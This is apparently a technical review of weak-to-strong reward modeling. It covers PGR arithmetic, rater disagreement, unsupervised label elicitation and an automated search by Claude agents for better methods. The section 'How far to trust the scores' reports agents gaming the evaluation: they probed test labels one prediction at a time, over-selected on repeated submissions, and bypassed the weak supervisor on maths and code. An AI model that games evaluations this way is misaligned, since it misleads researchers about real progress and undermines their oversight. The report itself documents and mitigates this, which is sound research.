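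Part of the gain may also come from how PGR is calculated, because the supervisors had not gone through the extra stage. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%, so PGR is 10%. If the extra stage adds one point to both the student and the ceiling model, PGR rises to 2/11, or about 18%, even though the student learns no more from the weak labels.

### Four explanations

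Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling went so much worse than the language tasks. One possibility is that the student lacks the raters' conventions, such as how long an answer should be or when the chatbot should refuse a request. Another is that it has learned these conventions but they are not salient. The supervisor's errors may also be unusually easy to copy, or disagreement among raters may blur the ceiling. These explanations make different predictions:

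| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The conventions are absent | Correct labels teach the student something that elicitation cannot bring out |
| The conventions are present but not salient | A few labels, or practice on similar text, produce a large gain |
| The supervisor's errors are easy to copy | The student agrees with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, and gets worse with further training |
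| Raters disagree | The ceiling is low, and PGR varies erratically |

The ChatGPT students copied their supervisors' errors. Their accuracy peaked early, and they often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors agreed with the raters. But the students on the language tasks did the same, and ideal early stopping helped them more, adding about 15 points to PGR. On the ChatGPT data, PGR stayed low even with ideal early stopping. Errors learned late in training therefore explain only a small part of the difference in PGR between the ChatGPT data and the language tasks. A student might still copy very simple errors from the start, as happened when Burns and colleagues put the weak model's answer in the prompt.

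The gain from training on the answers could occur because the conventions were present but not salient, or because they were absent and learned from the answers. Yao and colleagues found that accuracy on preference data rises with the accuracy of a linear probe. This also fits both explanations, since a probe can fail because a concept is missing or because it is hard to read out.

### What disagreement does to the measurement

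Rater disagreement cannot easily explain a consistently low PGR if it is random. Suppose there is a clear preference in every pair, but raters choose the wrong answer with probability η. A model that predicts the clear preference with accuracy a will then agree with the raters' choices at the rate

measured accuracy = η + (1 − 2η) × a

If the supervisor, student and ceiling model have true accuracies of 65%, 70% and 85%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 5/20, or 25%. If 25% of the test labels are flipped at random (η = 0.25), the measured accuracies are 57.5%, 60% and 67.5%, and PGR is still 2.5/10, or 25%. Random disagreement in the test data shrinks every difference by the same factor, so it makes PGR harder to measure but doesn't lower it on average. Random errors in the ceiling model's training labels would lower the ceiling, which on its own would raise PGR.

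Disagreement among raters can lower PGR if it follows a pattern. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters' choices reflect stable preferences, others depend on context, and others have no preference behind them. It also cites work that attributes some disagreement to differences in values. If the raters in a dataset lean a certain way, the ceiling model can learn that leaning from their labels, while the student gets only the supervisor's imperfect version of it. This is much the same problem as a missing convention.

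Ordinary reward models also do not show when raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. A supervisor of this kind would give its student confident labels even where raters disagreed, so the student could not tell which labels deserve less weight.

Better labelling can remove some of the ambiguity in preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improve substantially when trained on verified preferences collected under clear guidelines. Even with such guidelines, some preferences remained ill-defined or varied from person to person.

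### Public preference data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested weak-to-strong reward modeling on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They used a supervisor with about 1 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion from the Llama family, and a similar pair from the Qwen family. These are the results for ordinary training on the helpfulness data, averaged over three runs:

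| Models and dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 32% |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 73% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% | −88% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 173% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | −89% |

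PGR varies erratically, as the disagreement account predicts, because the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are tiny. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen ceiling model beat the supervisor by 0.26 points, or about six of the 2,332 test pairs. The student beat the supervisor by about ten pairs, which gives a PGR of 173%. But a low ceiling is only indirect evidence that raters disagreed, since these models may also have missed preferences that the raters shared.

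All six Llama students, including those trained on the harmlessness data, beat their supervisors by 1 to 5 points, so preference data does not always lead to poor results. However, these Llama models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have taught them many of the raters' conventions. Burns and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained.

The datasets also differ in what counts as a better answer. A Llama ceiling model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels was right on 79.3% of HelpSteer3's test pairs but only 61.0% of Anthropic Helpful's. Training the same model on correct Anthropic Helpful labels raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to 72.6%. A reward model that is accurate for one group of raters can evidently miss some of another group's preferences.

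Some of that gap comes from differences between the datasets other than their conventions. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 instead of human raters. Le and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences. Across all the datasets, models trained on correct labels scored about 5.2 points lower on a new dataset than models trained directly on that dataset. Using weak labels instead of correct ones lowered scores by only about another 1.2 points.

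The confidence term that worked well on the language tasks did not help much in reward modeling. With it, the student performed worse than its supervisor in 5 of the 12 combinations of models and dataset, compared with 3 of 12 under ordinary training. The term reinforces the student's own predictions, which helps only if those predictions resemble the raters' judgements.

Le and colleagues had more success with a penalty that discourages the student's internal activations from drifting too far during training:

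loss = (loss on weak labels) + λ × (average squared distance from the original activations)

For the Llama models on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised the student's gain over its supervisor from 1.7 to 3.6 points, and PGR from 32% to 67%. Early stopping on validation data raised the gain to only 2.5 points. The researchers then froze the trained students and fitted linear probes to them using correct labels. The probe was 4.1 points more accurate on the student trained with the penalty than on the one trained ordinarily on weak labels. This suggests that the student had useful information about human preferences and, in ordinary training, partly lost it while fitting the supervisor's labels.

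Probing the student before training would make that suggestion firmer. Burns and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on the language tasks, where training on weak labels made the true answer easier to read out from the student.

### Preferences without outside labels

If the conventions are already latent, a student should be able to learn them with no supervisor at all. Wen and colleagues tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using the same search for mutually predictable labels as on truthfulness and mathematics. The method, internal coherence maximization, scores a set of labels by

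score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α is usually between 20 and 50. For preferences, it is a contradiction to label both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The search for a high score works as follows:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the existing labels.
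3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the combination of labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score improves. If the score falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.

The search can revisit earlier labels, so poor early labels need not ruin the result. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the resulting labels.

One experiment tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca, a dataset of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The correct label for each test pair was the majority vote of four raters. The model trained on its own labels reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on single raters' choices. On this dataset, the model could already predict the majority's preference fairly well, and individual raters' labels were a noisier measure of that preference.

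Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that a much simpler method worked almost as well. They put a single Alpaca example with a randomly chosen label in the model's prompt. The model's accuracy was then within 1 percentage point of what it achieved with several correctly labelled examples, and much higher than with no example. A random label carries no information about which answers people prefer, so the example must have helped by showing the model what the task was. This is strong evidence that the preference was already present in the model but not salient.

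Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original method's results with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. The results of their own simple methods still support the broader finding that most of the skill was latent.

Elicitation did not recover all the accuracy gained from human labels. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 improved accuracy by roughly another 10 points when the model was trained on human labels, but most of the unsupervised methods did not improve at all. The researchers conclude that large training runs probably teach the model something new. On Alpaca, where each training label comes from one rater, more labels could also have improved accuracy by letting the model average out individual raters' mistakes, even if it learned no new convention.

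Tests on Claude models gave similar results. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 pairs, labeled either by their unsupervised method or by humans, to the standard Anthropic uses for its own models. The unsupervised labels gave a slightly better reward model with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels were better on average with the more capable Claude Sonnet 4. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet 4 model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so those labels contained information that the unsupervised method could not recover.

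The difference between the two kinds of reward model mattered less for the assistants trained with them. Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 with each kind, and a reward model based on Claude Opus 4 scored the two assistants about equally overall. The assistant whose reward model was trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

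### Poems about the sun

A preference can also be arbitrary, so that nobody could work it out from a general idea of quality. To test such a preference, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". They always counted that poem as the better one but did not tell the model this rule. Internal coherence maximization, run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did no better than random guessing.

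If every label followed the sun rule, the model could probably predict each label from the others, so that set of labels might score well. The same is true of labels that always favour the longer poem, or the poem that does not mention the sun, so the score provides no basis for choosing the right rule.

This limits elicitation without labels, but weak labels could solve the problem quite easily if their errors were random. Suppose a rater labels 100 pairs and picks the sun poem 70% of the time. The sun rule then matches about 70 labels, while an unrelated rule matches about 50 and would match 70 or more only about once in 25,000 cases. A student that considered a few hundred simple rules could therefore identify the right one despite 30 wrong labels. It could then apply that rule without error and be far more accurate than the rater.

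If the rater instead always chose the longer poem, and the longer poem was the sun poem in 70% of pairs, the labels would be just as accurate, but the student would learn to prefer long poems.

Many of a rater's conventions may resemble the sun rule. A pretrained model can represent length, politeness and refusals, but it can't learn from pretraining how much weight a particular company's raters give to each. The student doesn't lack a skill in the strict sense, because it already represents these features and only needs to learn how to combine them, but it still has to learn this from the labels. Methods that favour the student's own predictions over the labels could make things worse by moving the student away from what the rater wants.

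### An automated search for better methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for ways to raise PGR on preference data. The supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The researchers scored the students on held-out pairs from those datasets and on pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

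Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different vague suggestion about where to start. The agents could run experiments, share findings and code, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. After five days, the agents had reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000.

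The best methods that the report describes rely heavily on the student's own representations or judgements. One, which reached 0.93, combines contrast-consistent search with a form of trial and error:

1. Use contrast-consistent search to find a direction in the student's activations, with the two orders of each pair of answers in place of the "True" and "False" versions of a claim.
2. This direction separates better answers from worse ones at best, but it doesn't show which end is which. Choose the end that agrees with the weak labels on most examples.
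3. Give each example a weight. If the weak label agrees with the direction, use the higher of their two confidence levels. If they disagree, use a small fraction of the lower one.
4. Train the student briefly on the weak labels, drawing examples with high weights more often.
5. Stop using labels. Make small random changes to the student's trainable weights, and move in the direction of changes that make its judgements more confident and more consistent when the answers swap places.
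6. Repeat the whole procedure 16 times from different random starting points and average the predictions, leaving out extreme values.

The score for trial and error in the fifth step is

fitness = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the probability that the student gives to answer A when A comes first, and q the probability it gives to the other answer when that one comes first. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the student prefers A in both orders, and its fitness is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If p and q are both 0.9, it simply prefers whichever answer comes first, and its fitness is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

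A student that consistently preferred the worse answer would score just as well under this formula, so the method depends on the student already having a direction that matches the raters' preferences. The weak labels help select that direction. The choice in the second step requires only one bit of information, which a supervisor that is right slightly more than half the time can supply.

The other method, which reached 0.78, treats the student's untrained opinion as a prior and the weak label as evidence:

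1. Ask the pretrained student which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders. Average its preferences to get a prior probability for each label.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each example from features such as its confidence, the strength of the student's preference and whether the two agree.
3. Combine the prior and the weak label with Bayes' theorem to get a new label.
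4. Train the student on the new labels, use its predictions to update the estimates of reliability, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor, which is right 60% of the time on such pairs, prefers B. The new probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so the student's opinion prevails. If the student had no opinion, the probability for A would be 0.4 and the supervisor's label would prevail. The method can therefore correct the supervisor only on pairs where the student already leans the right way.

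A third method, at 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the structure of the student's representations, judged partly by whether similar examples have the same label. It too depends on the student grouping good answers together before it receives any weak labels.

These results are good evidence that, on this data, the student already had most of the skill the ceiling model showed after training on correct labels. They don't establish the same for the ChatGPT data, because OpenAI's raters may have followed different conventions, and a recent pretrained model was probably trained on far more text by or about chatbots than the GPT-4 models had been in 2023.

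### How far to trust the scores

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without improving the method. They could submit unlimited predictions, so the test set in effect became a validation set. One agent repeatedly trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation.

Selecting the best of many submissions can inflate a score even if no single step looks like cheating. If an agent submitted 1,000 equally good models and chance moved each one's PGR by about 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.16 too high. An error of that size could matter when comparing the best methods with each other, but it is too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

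Agents also extracted test labels for the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Selection through repeated scoring is harder to remove because it benefits any agent that uses the scores to choose its next experiment. A later set-up, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), requires a monitor to approve each agent's code and a separate evaluator to isolate the held-out data.

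Tests on other tasks are a better check, because the agents had developed the methods on chat preferences. The researchers took two methods and applied them to judging mathematical solutions and computer programs, adjusting their settings but not their steps:

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Below 0 |

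The result of 0.47 on code was still about twice that of the best method tuned by people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. One would expect this from a method that draws out a latent skill, since the student had less skill to draw out. The failure also shows that overriding a supervisor can do harm when the student's own judgement is poor.

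The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that treats the student's opinion as a prior. They used a preference dataset and training system from Anthropic's production work. The best version improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. The pretrained model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels, because Bayes' theorem returns roughly the supervisor's label when the prior is near 50%.

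Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the model had the relevant knowledge but that they failed to elicit it. They had asked it to choose between A and B in a single token, without letting it reason first, and they did not try richer ways of scoring the answers. Their explanation is plausible because pretrained models often score near chance on tasks that they turn out to be able to do. But a model that had not learned the raters' conventions would also show a weak preference. Training the model on correct labels and counting how many it needs would help distinguish the two explanations.
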